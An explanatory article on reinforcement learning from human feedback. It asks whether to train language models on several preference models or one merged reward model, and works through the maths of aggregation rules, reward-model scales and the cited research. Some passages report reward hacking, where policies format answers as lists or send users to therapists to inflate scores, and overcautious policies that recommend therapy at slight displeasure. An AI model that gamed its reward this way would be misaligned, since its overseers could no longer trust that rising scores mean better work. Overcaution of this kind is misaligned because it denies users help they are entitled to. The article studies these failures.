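# Several preference models or one reward model in reinforcement learning for language models

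## What is the choice between several preference models and a single reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF for qualities that no program can check, such as clarity or tact. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), traces the technique's origins in economics, philosophy and optimal control.

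Developers usually want a language model to meet several goals at once. An assistant should be helpful, refuse to help build a bomb, and be brief in both cases. These goals conflict often enough that the developer has to decide how much each one counts. The developer can do this before reinforcement learning starts, by building one reward model that covers every goal, or can keep a separate preference model for each goal and combine their scores during training.

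### From comparisons to scores

A preference model starts from a dataset of comparisons. Each entry holds a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response the judge preferred (the judge may be a person or another AI model). Developers usually build the preference model out of a language model, adding a small output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and response: the score. To connect scores with choices they use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, then

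$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$.

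The formula uses only the difference between scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. This is harmless with one preference model, but scores from two models need to be compared with care, because a response that gets a 3 for both helpfulness and safety is not necessarily as safe as it is helpful.

After this stage, the preference model takes over from the judges. *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's 2022 paper on replacing some human judgements with AI ones, notes that the reward in ordinary RLHF already comes from a model, not from immediate human oversight. People typically supply tens of thousands of comparisons beforehand, and the preference model extrapolates from these to score everything the language model writes in training.

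### The training loop

The policy is the language model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. In each round the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. (A developer with a single preference model can simply use it as the reward model.) The algorithm turns the scores into advantages, which measure how much better each response did than expected, and then changes the policy's weights. Lambert gives the general shape of that change, here with the advantage $A$ as the measure of how good the response was:

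$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right gives the direction to move the weights $\theta$ to make response $y$ to prompt $x$ more likely. The advantage is a single number. The response becomes more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how large the change is.

Algorithms differ mainly in how they work out what to expect. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains an extra network to predict it, typically about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without that network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one with the rest of its group:

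$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy writes four responses and the reward model scores them 5, 1, 2 and 2. The mean is 2.5, and the standard deviation is 1.5 when dividing by the number of responses, as *ClawGym II* (2026) does. The advantages are then +1.67, −1, −0.33 and −0.33, so the update makes the first response more likely, the second much less likely, and the last two slightly less likely. Dividing by three instead of four in the standard deviation would reduce the top advantage to 1.44. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, as well as on the group's size and the diversity of its rewards. Real groups are larger. The DeepSeekMath run used 64 responses per question.

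Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, but this doesn't matter here because adding 10 to all four scores would leave the advantages unchanged. *DeepSeekMath* presents this fit with reward models trained on comparisons as a strength of the method. If all four responses had the same score, however, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens especially on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard.

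Many recipes also include a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's response probabilities away from those of the starting model. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and β sets the price. The KL divergence is the average, over responses the policy itself writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the frozen copy's. It grows large when the policy favours responses that the starting model would hardly ever have given. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the course that goes with his book, derives the policy that solves this problem exactly. In that policy, the odds of response A against response B to the same prompt are

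$$\frac{\pi_\star(A)}{\pi_\star(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

The odds between two responses start at their value in the starting model, and the gap in reward shifts them towards the response that scored higher. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against its rivals by about 2.7 when β is 1, but by only about 1.1 when β is 10. PPO-style training traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it in a separate term of the objective, so it does not affect the advantages.

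By 2026 the penalty was far from universal. Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models, leave it out. He says this is partly because rewards that a program can verify, such as a passing test, are much harder to over-optimise than learned ones. That reason does not apply to preference models, whose scores are estimates of what judges would say.

Such guesses risk reward hacking, in which the reward goes up while the quality it was meant to measure falls or stands still. A policy might learn to write long, confident-sounding answers that score well but are no more helpful than its earlier short ones. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert calls this over-optimisation. Real quality usually improves early in training and then declines while the reward keeps climbing, so a developer who watches only the reward will miss the decline. Lambert names the KL penalty as the main remedy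 in practice.

### Where the merging happens

A single score has to cover many things, and Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotators' culture and the interface they used. All of these have to be combined into one number at one of four points between the judges and the finished policy.

The earliest point at which a developer can combine the concerns is inside the reward model. The developer asks judges which response is better overall, or pools comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about safety, and trains a single merged reward model on all the data. The balance between the concerns is then implicit in the model's weights, and changing it generally requires new data or another round of reward-model training.

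A developer can instead keep the preference models separate and combine their scores at every training step with an aggregation rule, such as a weighted sum or a minimum. This takes more computation, because each preference model is usually a language model that has to read every response. With 64 responses per question, three preference models require 192 scorings, while a merged model requires 64. The developer can change the balance between the preferences by editing a line of code, but the change won't affect a policy that has already finished training.

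Merging can also wait until the advantages. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) observes that GRPO computes advantages from nothing but the reward function's output, so different reward signals can each produce their own advantages from the same group of responses. The developer then combines those. It looks like a bookkeeping detail, but it can change which response wins. Take the four responses from before, treat their scores as helpfulness, and add a second model that scores brevity on a much narrower range:

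| Response | Helpfulness score | Brevity score | Advantage if the scores are added first | Sum of the two separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.1 | +1.68 | +0.25 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | −0.95 | +0.41 |
| C | 2 | 0.3 | −0.37 | −0.33 |
| D | 2 | 0.3 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

Adding the scores before computing advantages leaves brevity with almost no influence, and training reinforces A. Computing the advantages separately rescales both sets of scores to the same spread, so training reinforces B most strongly, even though it is the least helpful of the four answers. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the helpfulness model gives A a 98% chance of beating B, while the brevity model gives B only a 60% chance of beating A. Separate advantages discard that difference in strength. Whether this is a mistake depends on why the brevity scores were so close together. If the judges hardly cared about brevity,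 it should have little influence. But if the scores fell in a narrow range for some accidental reason, a plain sum nearly ignores a preference that the developer wanted to include.

The last option is to train one policy per preference and then combine the policies, for instance by averaging their weights or mixing the probabilities they give to each next word. No training run has to balance one preference against another, and the developer can change the balance later without more reinforcement learning. However, this requires a full training run for each preference. Another drawback seems to be that no policy is rewarded during training for satisfying several preferences at once.

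Unless the developer merges finished policies, the optimiser ends up with one number per response, because the update formula has room for only one. Taking a separate update for each preference model doesn't get around this. For two advantages $A_1$ and $A_2$ from the same response,

$$A_1 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta + A_2 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = (A_1 + A_2)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

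so adding the updates is the same as adding the advantages. (PPO and GRPO also clip large changes, which makes the equality inexact once the policy has moved away from the version that wrote the responses.) So "direct" use of several preference models still involves an aggregation rule. The developer who keeps the models apart gets to choose that rule and read it, whereas a merged reward model has an implicit one that came out of the data.

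### An early proposal for separate models

Koren (2023) argued for separate preference models in *Continuous Adversarial Quality Assurance*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. The post is mainly about RLHF as a whole, which it describes as a chain from human values through raters, their ratings and the reward model to the finished language model. Each link only approximates the one before, so optimisation at each step can exploit the errors of the last. Koren wants developers to keep attacking the weakest link and repairing it.

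In his discussion of the raters, Koren credits David Manheim with the idea of rating different features of a response separately, so that one response might score high on coherence, medium on usefulness and low on safety. Koren sees two practical benefits. A company could get usefulness ratings from real users and safety ratings from employees, who may be better judges of safety. It could also control the trade-off between usefulness and safety by explicitly choosing the function that combines the ratings into a single reward. He then applies the idea to Constitutional AI, in which an AI model judges responses by a written list of principles. He would train a separate preference model for each principle, or each group of related principles, instead of one model for the whole list, as Anthropic did.

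The post contains no experiment and leaves open which function a developer should use to combine the scores. This matters because a constitution with a dozen principles needs a rule for combining a dozen scores, and the brevity example shows that the choice of rule can make a large difference even with two. Koren's description of the chain also raises a difficulty for his proposal. If a policy can exploit the errors of one preference model, a dozen models give it a dozen sets of errors to exploit. Koren's argument doesn't establish whether the models would compensate for one another's errors or the policy would exploit the weakest model.

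He also suggests splitting preferences by person, which raises the same choice about where to merge them as splitting by principle. The reward model would receive a code for each rater and learn to predict that rater's verdict instead of the average, and the developer would decide afterwards how to combine the verdicts.

### What to judge the arrangements on

Koren's case rests mostly on control, meaning the developer's ability to set the balance between concerns and get a policy that reflects it. Developers can easily change a weight in a formula, but they care about the effect on the policy, and it is less obvious that doubling the weight on safety makes the policy safer by a predictable amount.

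Interpretability here means how well a developer can tell why a response earned its reward. Separate scores can show that a response earned a high reward because of its helpfulness despite a poor safety score, which a single total cannot show. But they help only to the extent that each model measures the quality it is named for. If a "helpfulness" model mostly responds to length, the breakdown will be misleading.

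The remaining criterion is how easily the policy can hack the reward, which means gaining reward without producing better output. This depends on the rule for combining scores as well as on the models. A large enough undeserved score from one model can outweigh low scores from all the others if the scores are summed, but not if the reward is the lowest score.

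## When do several rewards amount to a single reward?

Adding the updates from two preference models amounts to adding their advantages. With fixed weights, the same holds for the whole training objective. Suppose a developer wants to maximise a weighted sum of average rewards, where $r_i$ is the score from preference model $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta \sum_i w_i \, \mathbb{E}[r_i] &= \sum_i w_i \, \nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[r_i] \\
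&= \nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i r_i\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

The first expression describes training with separate preference models, and the last describes training with a single reward model that outputs their weighted sum. Both have the same effect on the policy. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) derive the same result for tasks with rewards at many steps in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*.

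So preference models summed with fixed weights cannot, in principle, produce a policy that one reward model could not. Any benefit has to come from somewhere else, such as more accurate scores or the chance to inspect them. Roijers and colleagues mention one possibility, which is that separate objectives may be easier to estimate than their sum. The equivalence covers a lot of current work, because *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes the weighted sum as the dominant practical approach for language models with several rewards. (Rescaling each reward within its group before summing breaks the equivalence, since the effective weights then vary from prompt to prompt.)

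Fixed weights can even give one score partial priority over another, if both scores are bounded. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on training search agents, adds a bonus for finding useful documents to a score for the final answer. Both run from 0 to 1, and the bonus has a weight of 0.25, so a fully right answer always outranks a fully wrong one, however good the search was. But a partly right answer can lose to a worse one that followed a better search. An answer that scores 0.4 after a perfect search gets a total of 0.65, while one that scores 0.6 after a useless search gets only 0.6. The priority doesn't hold for averages either. A policy that is right 90% of the time but whose searches are useless averages 0.90, while one that is right 80% of the time and searches perfectly averages 1.05.

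### What a minimum or a product can select

Suppose three possible answers to a prompt are scored on two preferences: A gets (0.9, 0.1), B gets (0.45, 0.45) and C gets (0.1, 0.9). If the first preference has weight $w$ and the second has $1-w$, then A's total is $0.1 + 0.8w$ and C's is $0.9 - 0.8w$. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is always 0.5 or more. B's total is always 0.45, so B never has the highest total. Ranking the answers by the minimum of their two scores puts B first, with 0.45 against 0.1 for A and C. Ranking them by the product also puts B first, with 0.2025 against 0.09.

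B is still a reasonable candidate. It is Pareto-optimal, which means that neither A nor C does at least as well on both preferences and better on one. But on a graph of the two scores, B lies below the straight line from A to C, and maximizing a linearly weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who can dig at a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site that has both in smaller amounts. The owner may well prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two clients, yet there may be no pair of prices at which that site has the highest total value.

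*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports this in small simulated tasks. A learner with linear weights struggled to find solutions where the edge bends inwards. Chebyshev scalarisation, which judges a solution by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point and so resembles a minimum, found several of them but still missed part of the range, even with 11 weight settings.

A language model trained with a KL penalty spreads its probability over several answers, so "selects" is slightly too strong. With β at 0.1, using equal weights multiplies B's odds against A by about 0.6, while using the minimum multiplies them by about 33. Whether a developer should want the minimum's shift toward B depends on the preferences. If they are helpfulness and safety, an answer that fails badly on one may be useless or dangerous, so a mediocre B is the best of the three. If they are warmth and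 brevity, A and C are probably both fine, and favoring B makes the model blander for no good reason.

### Averaging before or after aggregating

With a minimum, unlike a weighted sum, it matters whether we combine the scores for each answer or first average each score over the policy's answers. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time averages 0.5 on each preference. The table compares this policy with policies that always give the same answer.

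| Policy | Average scores | Equal-weight average | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always B | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Always C | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A or C, half the time each | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The mixed policy beats B if the developer averages each reward across answers and then takes the minimum, but it loses badly if the developer takes the minimum for each answer and then averages. The order also matters for the product. The mixed policy scores 0.25 if the developer averages first and 0.09 if the developer multiplies first, while B scores 0.2025 either way.

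Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) note in *It's a matter of timescale* that the order of averaging outcomes and aggregating rewards makes no difference to the best policy under a weighted sum, but can change it under a non-linear rule. Averaging first suits a company that processes thousands of videos a day and cares about its overall speed and power use. Aggregating first suits a patient, who goes through a treatment once and gets no benefit from the average outcome. Roijers and colleagues similarly note that a drug treatment policy that gives one patient full relief with severe side effects, and the next patient neither, may look excellent on average while serving both badly.

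Most chatbot users are more like the patient. Someone who receives a helpful but dangerous answer doesn't benefit from somebody else's safe but useless one. The usual training loop suits this case because it computes one reward per response and maximises the average.

Pursuing the minimum of the averages takes a different procedure. The developer has to track how the policy is doing on each preference and put the weight on whichever is currently lowest. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, sketch the general version for any smooth function $U$ of the average rewards $J_1, \dots, J_k$:

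$$\nabla_\theta \, U(J_1, \dots, J_k) = \sum_i \frac{\partial U}{\partial J_i} \, \nabla_\theta J_i$$

Each update is still a weighted sum, but the weights change as the policy changes. Non-linear rules like this can be hard to use in practice. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several inside PPO, including a smooth maximum and weights that grow as an objective nears its worst level. It reports failure modes, including noise that PPO's clipping could not adequately control.

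*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that taking the minimum of several average rewards gives the robust decision problem from decision theory, in which one plans for the worst of several possible reward functions. It adds that whether linear weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy depends on the geometry of the rewards that policies can achieve. This geometry is fairly favourable for language models, because their output is random and they can mix answers. Once the half-and-half policy is available, always giving B is no longer Pareto-optimal on averages, since the mixture does better on both. Equal weights can select the mixture, but it scores the same as always giving A, so they don't favour the more balanced policy.

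### What one reward can express

The same example shows why no single reward can reproduce the ranking given by the minimum of the averages. Under that rule, A and C tie and the mixture ranks above both. Under a single reward, the mixture's average is halfway between A's reward and C's, so if A and C tie, the mixture must tie with them.

Skalse and Abate prove this in general. They define a task as a ranking of all possible policies, and consider every way of ranking policies by their average rewards on several objectives. Their first theorem is that a single reward function can reproduce such a ranking only if a fixed linear weighting of the individual rewards can. This rules out ranking policies by their lowest-scoring objective, except in degenerate cases, such as when the same objective always scores lowest. It also rules out strict priorities, where the second objective only breaks ties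 on the first, and rules like "maximise helpfulness as long as average safety stays above a threshold". The theorem is related to one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, about when a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences.

That definition of a task matters because if the task were only to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward would exist for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter definition because training rarely reaches the optimum, so a reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. Their reasoning seems right for language models, where nobody expects to find the best possible policy.

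The theorem covers only rules that use the average of each score, so it does not apply to a rule that takes the minimum score for each response and then averages those minimums. The minimum of two scores for a finished response is a single number for that response, so it is an ordinary reward. The same is true of a product, or of a rule that gives zero to anything below a safety threshold. A merged reward model could in principle learn any of these.

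Skalse and Abate also show that when rewards build up over many steps, no reward function can, in general, apply a curved transformation to the total. They note an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where no sequence of actions leads back to an earlier state. Text generation with one score at the end has this shape, because every new word extends the text. Skalse and Abate set the exception aside because building the transformed reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment. Text generation doesn't require that knowledge, since the developer only has to score the complete response and apply the rule.

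### Zero points and scales

Anyone can therefore apply a non-linear rule to each response, but the rule needs scores that are meaningful without comparison to other scores. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so a model can add an arbitrary constant to them. This constant can differ between prompts because judges only compare responses to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) write it as $C(x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*.

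Suppose the second preference model adds 1 to each of its scores for the prompt with answers A, B and C. The scores become (0.9, 1.1), (0.45, 1.45) and (0.1, 1.9). The minimum now selects A, with 0.9 against 0.45 for B, and so does the product, with 0.99 against about 0.65, although neither the answers nor the judges' preferences have changed. The shift doesn't affect a sum under GRPO, because it cancels out. Negative scores, which are common in Bradley-Terry models, make products even worse, because a response that scores −2 and −3 gets a product of 6.

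Sums have trouble with scale instead. Turning the Bradley-Terry formula around gives the score gap that corresponds to a given level of agreement $p$ among the judges:

$$r_A - r_B = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 95% of judgements favour the safer of two responses, the gap between their safety scores is 2.94. If only 60% favour the more helpful one, the gap between their helpfulness scores is 0.41. If a developer adds the two scores with equal weights, a typical difference in safety therefore counts about seven times as much as a typical difference in helpfulness.

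That factor comes from how consistent the labels are, and the developer may never have decided that safety matters seven times as much. As with the brevity scores, the cause matters, because a small gap is fair if people's tastes differ but not if the instructions were vague or the annotators were tired. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* lists sensitivity to scale and mismatched calibration among the faults of weighted sums.

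A constant can correct a difference in scale, for instance by giving helpfulness seven times the weight. No constant can correct a difference in zero points, because it may vary from prompt to prompt. The product is unaffected by a change of scale, because doubling all of one model's scores doubles every product and GRPO then divides the doubling out. Unlike the sum, the product is affected by a shift in one model's scores, and the minimum is affected by both shifts and changes of scale.

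### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues fix the zero point by choosing a reference response for each prompt and calling a response "good" if a judge would prefer it to the reference. They then train on

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The same preference model scores the reference on the same prompt, so $C(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the sigmoid of the difference is the probability that the response beats the reference. We take the logarithm because rewards act exponentially under a KL penalty, through the factor $e^{u/\beta}$. When $\beta = 1$, this factor is the probability that the response is good. The trained policy then behaves like the starting model with its output filtered for good responses.

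Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores for several preferences. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the policy favours responses in proportion to the product of their chances of being good on each preference. If the judgements are independent for a given prompt and response, that product is the probability of being good on every preference, which is why they describe the sum as a logical AND. Independence would fail if, say, a rude tone made judges mark a response down for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

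The paper gives an example that shows the difference from a plain sum. One response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two preferences. Another has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. Adding the raw scores gives both responses exactly the same total, because the second response's very high score makes up for its poor one. Adding the transformed scores raises the balanced response's odds by a factor of about 1.8.

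The transformation also flattens high scores. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference multiplies a response's odds by about 10 with raw scores and by 1.01 with transformed ones. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned model can reliably tell two such responses apart, so the larger increase would mostly reward noise. Flattening also changes the balance between preferences. When a response's raw scores are 2.94 above the reference on safety and 0.41 above it on helpfulness, a small gain in the raw helpfulness score counts about eight times as much as the same gain in safety.

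The experiments used Anthropic's public comparisons, about 44,000 on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmlessness, to train a small preference model on each set. They then used PPO to fine-tune a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The reference for harmlessness was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, it was an estimate of the score that 85% of the starting model's responses would fall below.

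For each preference taken separately, training on the transformed reward gave better results than training on the raw one at every distance from the starting model, when scored by either a larger preference model or a prompted PaLM 2 model not used in training. The transformed reward also reduced reward hacking. Policies trained on raw scores drifted towards formatting answers as lists, which raised their helpfulness scores, and towards telling users to see a therapist or a lawyer, which raised their harmlessness scores.

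To test the combination, the researchers counted a response as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both preferences. They tried plain weighted sums with weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and compared the best of these with the transformed sum. The transformed sum won more often, both with PPO and when they picked the best of up to 191 samples. It led even when the policy stayed close to the starting model, where there is little room for reward hacking, so Wang and colleagues attribute that lead to the AND effect. Further from the starting model, the plain sum's results got worse and the transformed sum's lead grew.

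This is good evidence that the transformation has the effect its derivation predicts, but weaker evidence that developers should prefer it, because the measure of success is itself an AND that requires both helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer who would accept a slightly less harmless answer in return for a much more helpful one might score the same policies differently. The larger preference model that judged the combined results was also trained on the same comparisons, so it could share errors that come from the labels.

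Neither half of the method worked alone in tests on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because the shift cancels out. Applying the log-sigmoid with the reference fixed at zero hurt performance, because zero means something different on each prompt. The developer still has to choose a trade-off, but does so by setting reference levels instead of weights. With a lower reference for harmlessness, responses soon count as harmless enough, and training concentrates on helpfulness.

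### Is a single reward enough for safety?

Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether it is safe to train an AI system on any single number. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximising a reward could produce all the abilities that make up intelligence. They held that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that methods for special cases, such as several objectives, do not usually generalise. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single reward is the special case, because a system built for many rewards can also handle one.

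Vamplew and colleagues base part of their argument on the mathematics above, which shows that linear weights miss some trade-offs and cannot express strict priorities. The rest is about safety. Silver and colleagues imagined an agent that develops general intelligence by being rewarded for each round pebble it collects. Vamplew and colleagues found this alarmingly close to the thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. But the danger in both stories comes from what the reward leaves out. An agent with separate rewards for pebbles and seashells would be no safer, and a single reward that included human welfare would address the problem too.

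Their argument that separate rewards make mistakes easier to correct is stronger. People will probably not specify the right balance at the first attempt, and their priorities will change. Vamplew and colleagues therefore propose learning a set of policies for different trade-offs, choosing one, reviewing how it behaves and switching if necessary. Roijers and colleagues had already argued for working this way because people find it easier to choose between actual alternatives than to put weights on hypothetical ones. Separate rewards would also help explain an accident, since an agent with one reward can report only that its decision maximised that reward.

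Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert add in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that each objective can act as a safeguard against the others. For example, an agent that tried to make people happy by locking them in a pleasant cage would score very badly on autonomy. They also warn that the number of ways objectives can balance out grows exponentially with the number of objectives, so adding more may not make behaviour easier to predict. Someone also has to set each objective's scale and zero point, and an agent with conflicting objectives might have an incentive to disable some of them.

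A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post asked whether their approach was just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. If $V$ is the list of values and $S$ is the function that combines them, then the agent is maximising the single objective $S(V)$. The commenter saw two benefits that a single objective cannot provide: a person can inspect $V$, and can change $S$ while the system is running. Smith and colleagues replied that their agent learns each value separately and combines them only when it chooses an action. They agreed that the commenter's description would be fair if the combination happened in the reward.

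The usual training loop for language models combines the scores in the reward. The objection therefore applies to most uses of several preference models, including those that combine scores with a minimum or a log-sigmoid sum. The developer can still inspect the separate scores, but changing the combination rule does not change a policy that has already been trained. The cycle of review and correction that Vamplew and colleagues want would therefore require further training, a set of policies with different trade-offs, or a policy that accepts the weights as an input.

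## What is lost when preferences are merged before the policy is trained?

A single reward can express any fixed weighting of several preferences, so merging them loses nothing in principle. In practice, a merged reward model usually has to learn the balance from labelled comparisons. The balance it learns depends on how the judges labelled them and on whether the standard they applied can be inferred from the model's inputs.

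### Pooling the comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assistant that Anthropic trained using the score from a single preference model as the reward. Anthropic trained that model on two sets of comparisons by crowdworkers, now known together as HH-RLHF. For one set, the crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

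Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted so much that a preference model trained on data for only one did much worse than chance on the other. The researchers also trained models on about 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Models trained on a mixture could learn both standards, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. When the researchers instead multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

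Bai and colleagues suggest that the merged model may first identify the kind of conversation it is scoring and then apply the matching standard, and that larger models would do this better. If that is right, merging should work well only when the prompt reveals which standard applies.

A preference model that had learned both standards still didn't guarantee a balanced policy. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers found that these policies had over-optimised harmlessness while helpfulness could still improve. Refusing is easy to learn, and the data contained little guidance on how to write an excellent reply to a harmful request, because the workers had picked out the worse response. The researchers partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, without changing the reward model.

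Not all preferences conflict like this. Adding comparisons of summaries to the pool did not reduce accuracy on summaries or on the original data. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) found a similar contrast in language models trained on one preference after another. Instruction-following and honesty helped each other, while Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data caused some degradation.

### One principle per label

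*Constitutional AI* also used a merged model. For each of 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, a language model judged two responses by one principle, drawn at random from a list of 16. Anthropic mixed these labels with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness and trained one preference model on the combined data. The researchers report that sampling from 16 principles made the preference model notably more robust than using a single principle throughout, though this was a qualitative impression.

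The preference model isn't given the principle behind each label, so it learns something close to the average verdict. Suppose 15 principles favour neither of two responses and the sixteenth always favours the first. The first response then wins about 53% of the labels, a score gap of only 0.13. A separate model for the sixteenth principle, as Koren proposed, would show a wide gap. This dilution was probably mild in Anthropic's experiment, because many of the 16 principles were similar, but it would matter more for a long and varied constitution.

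Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, compare sampling rules at random to a judge choosing laws at random, who might apply a traffic law to a cybercrime case. For each pair of responses, they instead pick five of 100 rules, favoring those on which the two responses' ratings differ most and adding a bonus for relevance to the prompt. They label each pair using the average of its five ratings, then train one reward model on all the labels. In January 2025 their model had the top safety score on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Selecting rules this way reduces dilution, but the reward model still outputs a single number.

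AI labels make a merged model easier to revise. Overtrained policies in the Constitutional AI experiments became too harsh or added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Anthropic rewrote some of the labeling principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Revising human labels would have meant hiring people to compare responses again.

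### Hidden context and Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not part of the preference model's input, such as the rater's identity or the standard the rater was told to apply.

Suppose a user asks how to pick a front-door lock. Response A gives full instructions, and response B explains how a locksmith could help. If 60% of the labels follow helpfulness and always favour A, while 40% follow safety and always favour B, A scores 0.41 higher than B. A would have the same lead if all the judges applied one standard, found the responses nearly equal, and chose A six times in ten. The score therefore doesn't show whether A always loses on safety or is slightly better by a single standard, and any training that uses the score loses this distinction.

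Separate preference models would show when two objectives conflict, whereas a single merged score does not. In an example from *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), a user asks for a senator's home address. A reply that supplied an address scored 10.09 points higher than a refusal on helpfulness but 45.38 points lower on harmlessness.

With more than two responses, merging can also change the ranking. Add response C, a bare refusal. The helpfulness judges rank the responses A, B, C, and the safety judges rank them B, C, A. If the preference model sees every pair equally often, it learns the following:

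| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full instructions | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B: locksmith | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | +0.31 |
| C: refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

B now has the highest score, and the model predicts that judges will choose B over A 58% of the time, although they chose A in 60% of the labels. Nobody ranks C, the refusal, first, yet including it reversed the order of A and B. If the developer had never sampled a refusal, the model would have scored A above B.

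Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average win rate against the other candidates. This is equivalent to a voting rule called Borda count, in which candidates earn points for their position on each ballot. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Where the training loss is lowest, every response $y$ satisfies

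$$\text{avg}_z \, \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \text{avg}_z \, P(y \text{ beats } z)$$

where $z$ ranges over the candidates. The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts, and the right side is the actual one. The left side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any score. Real reward models share parameters across responses, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases where this sharing makes a model rank one response below another even though every judge prefers the first. Near-duplicate responses can also distort the scores. If the developer replaces divided votes with the majority's choice before training, the ranking follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins. A would then rank first because it wins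 both of its contests 60 to 40.

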